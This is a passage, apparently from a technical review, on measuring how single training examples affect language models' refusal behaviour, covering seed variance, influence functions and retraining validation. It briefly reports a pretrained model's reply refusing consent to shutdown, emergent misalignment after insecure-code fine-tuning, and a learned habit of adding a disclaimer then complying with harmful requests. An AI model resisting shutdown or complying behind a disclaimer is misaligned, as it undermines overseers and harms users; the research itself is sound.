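So the scores contain information about single deletions, but they often put two deletions in the wrong order. Some of the disagreement may come from noise that 50 seeds did not average out. Comparing the averages from 25 of the seeds with those from the other 25 would show how much. The published 95% interval for LoRIF, 0.385 to 0.408, accounts only for the choice of test blocks, so it is too narrow to show how the result would vary with 50 other deletions or 50 other seeds. The experiment measured loss on encyclopedia text, which is a smoother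 quantity than a count of refusals.

### When small differences grow

Pairing reduces noise only if two runs stay close after the deletion. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how long runs stay close. They trained an image classifier up to some point, copied it, changed the copy's weights slightly, and trained both networks to the end with identical random choices. They then measured how much the training loss rose along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. A large rise, called a *barrier*, means the two networks ended up in different low-loss regions.

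At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier. Changes of the same size made 0.5% of the way through training produced much smaller barriers. Halfway through, only very large changes, at 10% of the scale of the initial weights, produced any.

Although the runs separated, neither the barrier nor the distance between their weights grew exponentially during training. This suggests that the non-convex stability bounds for constant step sizes are far too pessimistic for ordinary training.

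Deleting an example changes the weights slightly at the first step that would have used it. When a network trains from scratch, the timing of that step could matter more than the example's content. If the example is in one of the first batches, deleting it may lead training to a different solution, even if the example is unremarkable.

Kwok and colleagues found that a trained network, the starting point for fine-tuning, is orders of magnitude more stable than a randomly initialised one. More pretraining didn't always improve stability. When they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps of pretraining, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers on two of the language tasks. OLMo, a larger language model, was also less stable in some cases when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems after longer pretraining. In the image experiments,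 larger batches and a slower increase in the learning rate made training more stable, while Adam made it less stable.

Pairing should therefore work better for safety fine-tuning than for pretraining. Its benefit still has to be measured for each model, because two networks can refuse equally often even with a barrier between them.

### How much fine-tuned models vary

Several 2026 papers report how much safety measurements vary when only the fine-tuning seed changes. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers a Mistral and a Llama model fine-tuned on several tasks in sequence. With plain fine-tuning, the final attack success rate over three seeds was 75.3% on Mistral (standard deviation 1.3 points) and 41.0% on Llama (standard deviation 2.5 points). Across the four training objectives compared, the standard deviations ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 points.

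*Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two random seeds for three ways of teaching Qwen3-8B to refuse. At matching points in training, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer differed by up to 2.3 percentage points between seeds. Over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declined, differed by up to 8 percentage points on one test.

Emergent misalignment can appear with one random seed and not with another. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code for comparison, with two seeds each. Two models became significantly more misaligned on both seeds, and three others did so on only one. Part of this inconsistency comes from the cutoff for significance. On a ten-point scale, the gap between the insecure and secure versions of Llama-3.1-70B was 0.99 on one seed (not significant) and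 2.06 on the other (significant). But the gap also varied for DeepSeek-V3.1, where the effect was clearest, from 3.06 on one seed to 4.42 on the other.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), the team behind *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks building new datasets to improve a model's accuracy on reasoning problems in Greek before measuring how much accuracy varied with the random seed. Three runs of one configuration, differing only in seed, scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than any difference between datasets or recipes that they had been trying to interpret. Yet all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, so one behaviour can be stable across runs while another varies a lot. Researchers should therefore measure the noise separately for each behaviour they care about.

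### How many runs one example takes

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the standard formula for the number of runs needed in each arm of a comparison (here, training with the example and training without it):

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\text{power}})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, $\Delta$ is the effect to detect, and the two $z$ values depend on the error rates we accept. With their $\sigma$ of 4.4 points, they would have needed about 11 seeds per arm for a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 for one of 3.2 points, which in both cases is more than they could run.

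One example out of thousands will usually have a much smaller effect. If 10,000 refusal examples raised the refusal rate from 0% to 100% and each contributed equally, each would be worth 0.01 percentage points. Deleting an unusually influential example, worth 0.05 points, would lead the model to answer one more request in roughly every four runs of a 520-request test.

Take $\Delta = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 2$, which is within the range that *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* reports. For a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect), the $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, so

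$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{2.8 \times 2}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 25{,}000.$$

That is 25,000 runs with the example and another 25,000 without it. Pairing the runs reduces the number. If the refusal rates of paired runs have correlation $\rho$, their difference has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, so $n(1-\rho)$ pairs are needed. With a correlation of 0.9, that is about 2,500 pairs, or 5,000 runs.

| Effect on refusal rate (points) | Independent runs per arm | Pairs, if $\rho = 0.9$ |
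|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.2 | 1,600 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 25 |
| 1 | 63 | 6 |

(For the smallest samples the formula is slightly optimistic, because it treats $\sigma$ as known.)

These figures are for one example chosen in advance. Testing all 10,000 refusal examples would take about 25 million runs, even if all the tests shared one set of full-data runs. At a 5% significance level, around 500 examples with no effect would seem to have one. Correcting for this by dividing the significance level by 10,000 raises the number of pairs needed per example from 2,500 to about 9,400.

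The value of $\sigma$ is also uncertain, because three seeds are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If three normally distributed results have a sample standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 1 to 12.6 points. Since $n$ grows with the square of $\sigma$, the estimate of 25,000 runs per arm could be anywhere from about 7,000 to about a million.

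Larger effects take far fewer training runs to detect. If we delete 100 such examples together and their effects add up, the refusal rate moves by 5 points, which a few runs per arm would be enough to detect. But we can't tell from the result how the effect is divided among the 100 examples.

It can also help to measure refusals of a single request. If a model refuses to explain the innocuous-sounding laboratory procedure only because of one training example, the effect of deleting that example could easily be lost in the noise of the overall attack success rate, but a handful of runs would show it on the request itself. Leave-one-out retraining is therefore practical when someone already suspects that a particular example controls a particular answer, but impractical for searching a whole dataset for small effects on an overall refusal rate.

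### Changes in the spread between runs

So far, the effect of an example has meant its effect on the average model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define *distributional influence* more broadly, as any chosen measure of the difference between the results of training with the example and without it. Let $X$ be the measurement on a model trained with the example and $Y$ the same measurement on a model trained without it. They consider three measures of the difference between $X$ and $Y$.

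- The change in mean, $\mathbb{E}[Y] - \mathbb{E}[X]$ in the sign convention used here, is the ordinary leave-one-out effect averaged over training noise.
- The change in variance, $\mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Var}(X)$, measures whether deleting the example makes training less predictable.
- The Wasserstein distance measures how far we would have to move the results in one distribution to turn it into the other. With equal numbers of runs of each kind, sort both sets of results, match them in order, and take the root mean square of the differences. It responds to changes in the mean, the spread and the shape.

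The variance matters for safety because a developer releases one model, not the average of many. Suppose refusal rates across training runs are normally distributed with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 2 points, and a model that refuses less than 85% of harmful requests is unacceptable. About 0.6% of runs then produce an unacceptable model. If deleting an example raises the standard deviation to 4 points without changing the mean, the example's ordinary leave-one-out effect is zero, but the share of unacceptable models rises to 10.6%.

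Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing training data from small models can change how much predictions vary between runs while barely changing the average prediction. In an artificial regression task, deleting one data point shifted the average prediction the most, but deleting a different point barely moved the average and made predictions vary much more. For a network that reads handwritten digits, they used influence functions to choose images whose removal should reduce the variance without changing the mean much, and retraining without those images had the predicted effect.

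They also ranked random subsets of the training data by influence on the mean and by influence on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8% for the concrete network and 11% for the digit network. Unrelated rankings would overlap by 10% on average, so knowing which subsets most affected the mean did not help identify those that most affected the variance. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because they trained 50 models per subset, and a variance estimated from 50 normally distributed results has a standard error of about 20% of the true variance.

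Detecting whether one example changes the variance of the results can take even more runs than detecting whether it changes the mean. For normally distributed results, detecting a 1% change in the standard deviation with 80% power requires about 78,000 independent runs with the example and the same number without it.

### A training recipe or one particular model

"What does this example do?" can be a question about a training recipe or about one model. For a recipe, we ask how the results would change, on average or in distribution, if people trained repeatedly without the example. For one model, we hold the starting weights, data order and every other random choice fixed, and ask how that model would have turned out. Writing $\omega$ for all the random choices, the single-model effect is

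$$\Delta_i(\omega) = m(A(S^{\setminus i}, \omega)) - m(A(S, \omega)).$$

If fixing $\omega$ makes training fully deterministic, two runs measure this effect exactly. The recipe's leave-one-out effect is the average of $\Delta_i(\omega)$ over all $\omega$, so a paired experiment such as the one on GPT-2 small measures many single-model effects and averages them.

The two answers can be very different. In the sample-size example, the paired differences average 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. Deleting the example would therefore change a typical model's refusal rate by many times the recipe effect. If the differences are normally distributed, the change would go in the opposite direction in about 48% of models. Each change is real and repeatable for its own model, but it is a poor predictor of the change in the next training run.

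It also matters which stages of training count as part of the recipe. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of about a billion parameters on each of 25 datasets, using three seeds per dataset. They then gave each pretrained model the same safety training with two different seeds, producing 150 models, and measured how often each one failed to refuse each of about 3,200 adversarial requests. Two models' failure rates correlated at 0.984 across requests when only the safety-training seed differed, and at 0.811 when the pretraining seed differed too. Using different pretraining data lowered the correlation only a little further, to 0.779.

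A leave-one-out result for a refusal example may therefore hold for one model and fail for another pretrained on the same data. The seed for safety training affects the overall level of refusal, but barely affects which requests get through. Chang and colleagues attribute 19% of the variance in average non-refusal rates to that seed, 32% to the pretraining run and 49% to the pretraining data.

Reusing a seed does not always fix $\omega$. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed, data order and starting weights. The new models agreed with the original, and with each other, barely more than models from different seeds did. The two new runs differed only in small nondeterministic variations in GPU calculations. This result fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that changing one starting weight is enough to make two runs diverge.

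Retraining can therefore answer the single-model question for a pretraining example only if every calculation in the run is reproducible. For a refusal example, an investigator can start from the saved pretrained model and repeat only the safety training, which is shorter and easier to make deterministic. That would be the right experiment for finding out why a released model answered a particular harmful request. A developer choosing data for the next model needs the recipe effect instead, which requires either repeated runs or an estimate that takes less compute.

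## How influence is computed for a language model

An influence function needs only the finished model and calculus, not the retraining used in leave-one-out tests. For a language model, the calculation requires approximations, and some of them change what the result means.

### The derivation

Training looks for the weights $w$ that minimise the average loss $J(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \ell(w, z_j)$. For a refusal example, $\ell$ is usually the *cross-entropy* of the answer, which is the negative log-probability of its tokens (words or pieces of words) given the request. Add a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ to $z_i$, as before, and let $w(\varepsilon)$ be the weights that minimise

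$$J(w) + \varepsilon\,\ell(w, z_i).$$

The first assumption is that this has exactly one minimum for every small $\varepsilon$, since otherwise $w(\varepsilon)$ is not well defined. The second is that training reaches the minimum. The gradient there is zero:

$$\nabla J(w(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(w(\varepsilon), z_i) = 0.$$

This equation holds for every small $\varepsilon$, so we can differentiate both sides with respect to $\varepsilon$ and then set $\varepsilon = 0$:

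$$H\,\frac{dw}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell(w, z_i) = 0, \qquad H = \nabla^2 J(w).$$

$H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The third assumption is that $H$ is invertible, which rules out directions with no curvature. We can then solve for $dw/d\varepsilon$ and apply the chain rule to the measurement:

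$$I_i = -\,\nabla m(w)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(w, z_i).$$

The rightmost factor, $\nabla \ell(w, z_i)$, is the direction that raises the loss on the example fastest. The minus sign is there because giving the example extra weight moves the model the opposite way. $H^{-1}$ converts the gradient into a change in the model's weights. The weights move little in directions where the loss curves steeply, because even a small movement makes the other examples fit much worse, and they move far in directions where it is nearly flat. $\nabla m(w)$ converts the change in the weights into a change in the measurement. For the single 0 among the 100 labels, the three factors are 1.98, 1/2 and 1, which with the minus sign gives $-0.99$ as before.

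A positive $I_i$ means extra weight on the example raises $m$, so removing the example should lower $m$ by about $I_i/n$. Papers use different formulas for this. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses minus the derivative of the test loss, so a positive score means the model would become less confident without the example. Li, Le and colleagues get the same sign in LoRIF by multiplying two loss gradients and leaving out the minus sign. A positive score is reassuring if $m$ is the log-probability of a refusal, but worrying if $m$ is the log-probability of a harmful answer.

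### Curvature can reverse a ranking

This second toy model has two weights and 100 training labels. Each label is a number between 0 and 1 for how firmly the model should refuse a request. Ninety labels belong to common requests, for which the model outputs $w_1$, and ten belong to rare requests, for which it outputs $w_2$. The loss is half the squared error, so training sets each weight to the mean label of its group.

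Every common example has label 1 except A, which has label 0, so $w_1 = 0.989$. Every rare example has label 1 except B, which has label 0.5, so $w_2 = 0.95$. The measurement is $m = w_1 + w_2$. The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 0.9 and 0.1, because 90% of the examples constrain $w_1$ and 10% constrain $w_2$.

| | Example A (common) | Example B (rare) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient on its own weight | 0.989 | 0.450 |
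| Score without curvature | −0.989 | −0.450 |
| Influence, with curvature | −1.099 | −4.500 |
| Estimated change in $m$ on removal | 0.0110 | 0.0450 |
| Exact change in $m$ on removal | 0.0111 | 0.0500 |

Without the curvature term, A looks more than twice as influential as B, but with it, B is about four times as influential as A. Retraining confirms that B has more influence. The model fits A worse, but 89 other labels constrain A's weight, $w_1$, while only nine constrain B's weight, $w_2$. An example about a rare kind of dangerous request could, like B, affect parameters that few other examples constrain.

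### Damping

None of the three assumptions holds for a language model. Many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, so the minimum isn't unique and $H$ may not be invertible. Developers also stop training before it converges, where the loss may even curve downwards in some directions. Fine-tuning adds another mismatch. A unique minimum would depend only on the fine-tuning data, whereas a customer's fine-tuned model owes its refusals mostly to the weights it started from. (The MAGIC method of Ilyas and Engstrom avoids these assumptions by differentiating through the training run itself.)

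*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) replaces $H$ with $G + \lambda\,\mathrm{Id}$, where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix. $G$ is the *Gauss-Newton Hessian*, which is obtained by treating the network's outputs as linear in its weights near their current values and never has negative curvature. The positive number $\lambda$ is the *damping*. Along a direction with curvature $\mu$, the formula divides by $\mu + \lambda$ instead of $\mu$, so a flat direction no longer causes division by zero.

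The resulting formula is the exact derivative for a different problem, which Bae and colleagues described in 2022. The problem is to adjust the finished model to fit $z_i$ slightly better or worse, with one penalty for changing its outputs on the training data and another for moving its weights. Grosse and colleagues call the solution the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). It describes a small adjustment to one trained model, not a new training run, and they expect it to miss large reorganisations that happen during training. An influence score can therefore match the PBRF closely and still estimate the leave-one-out effect poorly.

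Damping also shrinks the scores of examples like B the most. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ in each layer to a tenth of the average curvature. In the toy model, $\lambda$ is then 0.05, and the estimate for B falls from 0.045 to 0.030, further below the true effect of 0.05. When $\lambda$ is above about 0.57, A ranks first again.

There is no standard damping value. Li, Le and colleagues followed the one-tenth rule in their experiments with LoGRA, but their public code for LoRIF uses a factor of 0.5. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used almost no damping for one benchmark and a hundredth of the average curvature for another. Two teams could therefore rank the same refusal examples differently without either making a mistake.

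### Inverting a matrix nobody can store

A model with 52 billion weights has a Hessian with $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. At four bytes each, they would fill about 11 billion terabytes.

We need only the product of the inverse with $\nabla m$, not the whole inverse. We can compute this product once for each measurement, then take its dot product with the gradient of every training example. Koh and Liang approximated it iteratively, multiplying vectors by the Hessian without constructing the full matrix. But Grosse and colleagues note that this often takes thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and that the whole process must be repeated for every measurement.

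They used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) instead. It works as follows.

1. Ignore interactions between layers, so that $G$ splits into one block per layer.
2. For a single token, the gradient of a layer's weight matrix is the product of two vectors: the layer's inputs $a$ and the gradient $s$ with respect to its outputs. Treat $a$ and $s$ as independent. The block then factors into two small matrices, the averages of $aa^\top$ and $ss^\top$.
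3. Find the eigenvectors of the two small matrices. Combined in pairs, they give a full set of directions for the layer's weights.
4. Measure the average squared gradient along each of these directions, and use it as the curvature there. This is the eigenvalue correction.
5. Add $\lambda$ to each curvature and divide by the result.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the full block would have $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ entries. The two small matrices have 285 million between them, and the corrected curvatures add another 67 million.

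### The 52-billion-parameter experiments

Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues studied four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They included only the weights in the layers that process each token separately and treated the attention layers as fixed. Computing gradients for the whole pretraining corpus would have taken as much computation as pretraining, so they scanned a sample, which in most experiments contained at least 10 million sequences.

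One experiment computed influence on the log-probability of a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training sequences only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest, the most influential sequence was a scene from a novel in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. These models were pretrained but not fine-tuned, so the result can indicate where in pretraining such a reply could have come from, but not why a fine-tuned assistant would choose it.

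No single sequence had a large effect. Grosse and colleagues scale influence so that a value of 1 means that adding one copy of a sequence raises the log-probability of the whole reply by 1. Across the eight replies they plotted, values above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. (A value of 0.1 makes the reply about 11% more likely.)

However, the distribution had a heavy tail. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the reply. For the shutdown reply, the power law fitted to the tail has infinite variance, so the largest influence in a sample is a poor guide to the largest in the whole corpus, which a fragility estimate would need.

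### Leaving out the curvature

The simplest way to save computation is to drop $H^{-1}$ and take the dot product of the two gradients. This has its own justification. One step of gradient descent on $z_i$ with step size $\eta$ changes the measurement by about $-\eta\,\nabla m^\top \nabla \ell(w, z_i)$. A method called TracIn adds up such terms over checkpoints $w_1, \dots, w_K$ saved during training. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes its score for a test example $z_q$ as a sum of dot products weighted by the learning rate:

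$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k\, \nabla \ell(w_k, z_i)^\top \nabla \ell(w_k, z_q).$$

TracIn doesn't assume that training converged or that the minimum is unique, but it leaves out how later training steps undo or amplify each change. This later effect is the difference between A and B in the two-weight example, where later steps on 89 other labels would pull $w_1$ back.

Grosse and colleagues found that plain dot products matched the PBRF less well than EK-FAC did. This comparison gives EK-FAC an advantage, because the PBRF contains the same curvature term. But they also looked at the top sequences for the 810-million-parameter model, and those chosen by dot product had no noticeable relationship to the reply under study.

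Another way to reduce computation is to multiply every gradient by the same random matrix, which gives much shorter vectors with roughly the same dot products and also shrinks the curvature matrix. TRAK and LoGRA both do this. Yu and colleagues timed the scoring of 5,000 documents against 200 queries on one GPU, using a model with 4 billion parameters, of which fine-tuning adjusted about 130 million. TRAK took under 3 hours, while a job that produced EK-FAC scores and two simpler ones took 39 hours.

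### Storing the gradients

An auditor with many questions about one model would want to compute the training gradients once and store them. Even the shortened gradients take up a lot of space. Li, Le and colleagues found that LoGRA spent 96% of its query time for GPT-2 small loading them from disk. LoRIF compresses the gradients further.

One layer of the language model OLMo-3-7B has 4,096 by 11,008 weights, or about 45 million. In one configuration, random projection reduces the layer's gradient to a 32 by 86 matrix with 2,752 entries. LoRIF approximates this matrix by the product of one column and one row, so it stores only $32 + 86 = 118$ numbers. LoRIF also approximates the curvature, keeping only the few hundred directions in which the training gradients vary most and treating the rest as having no curvature beyond the damping.

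Li, Le and colleagues judged the quality of a ranking by a *tail-patch score*, because retraining a 7-billion-parameter model many times was too expensive. They took one more training step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much this raised the probability of the answer under study.

| Model | Method | Storage (GiB) | Seconds per 1,000 queries | Tail-patch score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
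| OLMo-3-7B | LoGRA | 1,638.6 | 782 | 0.546 |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, same projection | 80.9 | 36 | 0.495 |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, larger projection | 647.4 | 470 | 0.986 |
| Apertus-70B | LoGRA | 1,815.1 | 1,088 | 0.177 |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF | 333.7 | 223 | 0.262 |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, larger projection | 1,334.7 | 844 | 0.391 |

With the same projection, LoRIF used about a twentieth of the storage and lost a little quality. For OLMo-3-7B, compressing a projected gradient to one column and one row keeps only 31% to 39% of its squared size. But the saved space allows a larger projection, which more than makes up for the lost quality.

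The method still requires computing every gradient once. This took about 68 hours on one GPU for the 2.2 million fine-tuning examples of OLMo-3-7B, and at least 180 hours on two GPUs for the 3.8 million of Apertus-70B. To save time, Li, Le and colleagues truncated examples to 1,024 or 512 tokens. If an example contains long reasoning before a refusal, truncation may remove the refusal.

Li, Le and colleagues also searched the OLMo-3-7B data for examples that both LoRIF and LoGRA ranked first for many queries but that a similarity search missed. One was a request for a discriminatory monologue, presented as neutral documentation of an alternate reality. The answer in the training data contains reasoning about whether the request is safe, then a disclaimer, then the monologue. The example ranked first for queries on quite different sensitive subjects, including the psychological effects of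 verbal abuse. The researchers suggest that the model had learned a general habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying. That is plausible, but they picked this example because it fitted the pattern, and they did not retrain the model without it.

### Turning refusal into something differentiable

The formula requires $\nabla m$, and a refusal rate has no useful gradient. The usual behavioural proxy is the average log-probability of a set of written answers. For a set $Q$ of harmful requests $x$ paired with refusals $y$,

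$$m(w) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(x,y)\in Q} \log p_w(y \mid x).$$

The influence on this average is the average of the influences on the separate refusals, so one combined gradient is enough for the whole set. Luo and colleagues' proxy for abstention is an average of this kind, while Grosse and colleagues used the log-probability of a single reply.

The proxy can move in the opposite direction from the refusal rate because it covers only particular wordings. Suppose a model refuses a request with "I can't help with that" 60% of the time and "Sorry, I won't do that" 30% of the time. After a change to the training data, it uses the first wording 30% of the time and the second 65%. The total chance of refusing has risen from 90% to 95%, but a proxy that measures the log-probability of the first wording has fallen by 0.69.

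Logarithms also give a lot of weight to requests that the model almost never refuses. Raising the probability of a refusal from 0.1% to 0.2% improves the proxy by 0.69, exactly as much as raising it from 50% to 100%, even though the expected refusal rate on that request rises by only 0.1 percentage points instead of 50. An example could therefore have a large positive influence on the average while barely changing how often the model refuses.

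We could use written harmful answers instead. A positive influence would then mean that an example makes those answers more likely. The two proxies may not change in opposite directions, since fine-tuning on evasive answers might make both the refusals and the harmful answers less likely.

A judge evaluates the whole answer that the model generates, and no fixed set of answers can reproduce that evaluation. A model that has learned to add a disclaimer and then comply might open with words typical of a refusal before giving harmful instructions. A proxy that covers only the opening words would score this as safer behaviour, while the judge would count it as a successful attack. The cutoff between safe and unsafe also causes the same problem as the threshold in the 100-label model.

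### Tokens, length and normalisation

The gradient of a training example is a sum over its tokens, so its influence score splits into a score for each token. These token scores help explain errors in the scores for whole documents, but they don't measure the effect of deleting a single token, because the network carries information between positions.

Yu and colleagues studied this in October 2026 by teaching Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. The model could only have learned these facts from documents they had written, so they could check whether each method ranked those documents first. They measured *recall*. If $N$ documents teach a fact, recall is the share of them that appear in the top $N$.

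Most methods did badly, and the better ones lost recall as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, with TRAK falling from about 0.9 to below 0.1 and EK-FAC from 0.70 to 0.45. Safety data are also repetitive, with many similar refusals. Low recall can be correct, however, because each of 50 interchangeable documents should have a leave-one-out effect close to zero.

Yu and colleagues identified two causes of low recall. One is that standard scores average over the whole document, although only a few tokens carry the fact. The other is the loss. If the model gives a token probability $p$, then

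$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

When the model gives a token probability $p = 0.99$, the factor $1 - p$ makes the token's gradient a hundredth of its log-odds gradient, so a well-learned refusal can get a tiny influence score. An exact inverse Hessian would partly compensate, because tokens predicted with high confidence also contribute little curvature, but damping limits this compensation.

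They tried two remedies: replacing cross-entropy with negative log-odds, and averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document. One test used plain dot products, 50 documents per fact, and an equal number of one-line distractors that copied the query's format but described a different function.

| | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

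The improvement was smaller on a harder task where the model had to learn rules for sorting objects. There the two remedies together raised EK-FAC's average recall from 0.19 to 0.55, while BM25, a standard search method that only matches words, scored 1.00. On an existing benchmark of real facts, using log-odds helped every method that Yu and colleagues retrained with, but keeping only the top ten tokens made little difference.

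Document length also affects the scores. The distractors were about 12 tokens long and the real documents about 240, so dividing by length favoured the distractors. With log-odds and EK-FAC, average recall was 0.18 when the score was the mean over tokens and 0.99 when it was the sum. Other methods normalise the gradients instead. LESS, which adapts TracIn to choose fine-tuning data, uses the cosine similarity between gradients so that long answers don't dominate, then selects the top 5% of examples.

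These choices may improve a ranking, but with most of them the score no longer estimates the leave-one-out effect. The derivation requires the loss used in training, added up over tokens in the same way. A cosine ignores the size of the gradient, so an example that barely moves the model can score as high as one that moves it a lot. Averaging the ten highest token scores discards the negative ones, so an example that mostly works against a refusal can still receive a positive score. This is acceptable for someone who only wants a list of examples to inspect, but estimating how many points the refusal rate would fall requires the original units.

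Yu and colleagues also used only queries with one-token answers. A written refusal may have 40 tokens, most of them predictable from the first few, so a proxy that averages over all 40 could give little weight to the part that determines whether the model refuses.

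## Whether influence estimates match retraining

The choice of damping, loss and token weighting can change which refusal examples get the highest influence scores. To check the scores, researchers retrain the model on altered data and compare the results with the predictions. Between 2020 and 2024, most such comparisons for neural networks showed poor agreement, although researchers disagreed about whether the estimates or the tests were flawed. In 2025, predictions from Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC method matched retraining results almost exactly, but under conditions that limit its use for studying refusals.

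### The linear datamodeling score

Deleting a single example has such a small effect that measuring it takes a great many training runs, so researchers usually delete many examples at once. The standard test is the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) analyses how it behaves.

1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training data, often containing half of it each.
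2. Train models on each subset with several seeds, and average the measurement over the seeds.
3. Predict the measurement for each subset by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the $M$ predictions and the $M$ averages.

Researchers repeat this for many *queries* (test inputs on which they measure loss or log-probability) and average the correlations. An LDS of 1 means that the scores rank all the subsets correctly for every query.

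Although the LDS tests groups of examples, it is also evidence about single examples. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) prove in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that if the effects of removing examples add up, the ordinary correlation between estimated and true effects is the same across random subsets as across single examples. This holds whatever share of the data the subsets leave out.

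However, the LDS ignores scale, so scores that are all a hundred times too large get the same LDS as correct ones. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC to plot them beside the true losses, because the predictions had the wrong order of magnitude.

### How training noise lowers the score

Averaging over a few seeds leaves some training noise, which pulls the LDS towards zero. Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance of the true averages between subsets, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance between seeds on the same subset. Their ratio $\lambda = \sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$ is the noise-to-signal ratio, which is unrelated to the damping that the previous section called $\lambda$. If $\rho$ is the correlation we would get with unlimited seeds, then with $R$ seeds per subset we get

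$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}.$$

Vary and colleagues derive this for the ordinary correlation and convert it to a rank correlation by assuming predictions and outputs are jointly Gaussian. In their experiments, the two correlations differed by at most about 0.02.

They estimated $\lambda$ as 3.43 for ResNet-9, a small image classifier trained from scratch on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Their estimates were 0.19 for BERT fine-tuned on QNLI, a question-answering dataset, and 0.39 for GPT-2 small fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. For ResNet-9 with five seeds, the divisor is $\sqrt{1 + 3.43/5} \approx 1.30$, so a true correlation of 0.50 would be measured as about 0.39.

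| Model | $\lambda$ | A true 0.50 with 1 seed | With 5 seeds | With 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| BERT | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Noise matters much less for the two language models, which start from pretrained weights. For GPT-2, EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models had an LDS of 0.464 with five seeds. By the formula, removing the remaining noise would raise this only to about 0.48, so most of the shortfall from 1 must have another cause.

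Vary and colleagues also show how to correct for noise without running many seeds. With two seeds per subset, the differences between the two runs give an estimate of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Subtracting half of this estimate, the noise left in each two-seed average, from the variance of the averages gives an estimate of $\sigma_F^2$. The correlation is then computed with this estimate in place of the variance of the averages. On CIFAR-10, this left less bias than averaging 20 seeds without the correction.

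Using few subsets causes a separate, downward bias in the measured rank correlation. If the true correlation is 0.48 and the data are Gaussian, an experiment with ten subsets gives 0.44 on average. On CIFAR-10, corrected estimates from 32 subsets were as accurate as uncorrected estimates from 96.

All these ratios are for subsets containing half of the data, and noise matters far more for smaller deletions. If the effects of individual examples are additive, removing $k$ random examples out of $n$ produces a variance proportional to $k(1 - k/n)$. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, this factor is 12,500 when half are removed, 495 for 1% and about 1 for a single image. If the noise stays the same, $\lambda$ rises from 3.43 to about 87 for 1% and about 43,000 for one image. With one independent run per deletion, even perfect predictions would have a correlation with the retraining results of only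 0.11 for 1% deletions and 0.005 for single images.

### The argument over fragile estimates

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, made the best-known case against influence functions. "Fragile" here describes the accuracy of the estimates, not the model's behaviour. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. They deleted one example, continued training from the finished weights, and compared the actual change in loss on one test flower with the influence estimate.

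The rank correlation was 0.97 with *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the network's width grew from 8 to 50 units, and it fell as the number of layers increased. Basu and colleagues linked the effect of depth to curvature, since deeper networks had a more sharply curved loss, which a tangent approximates less well.

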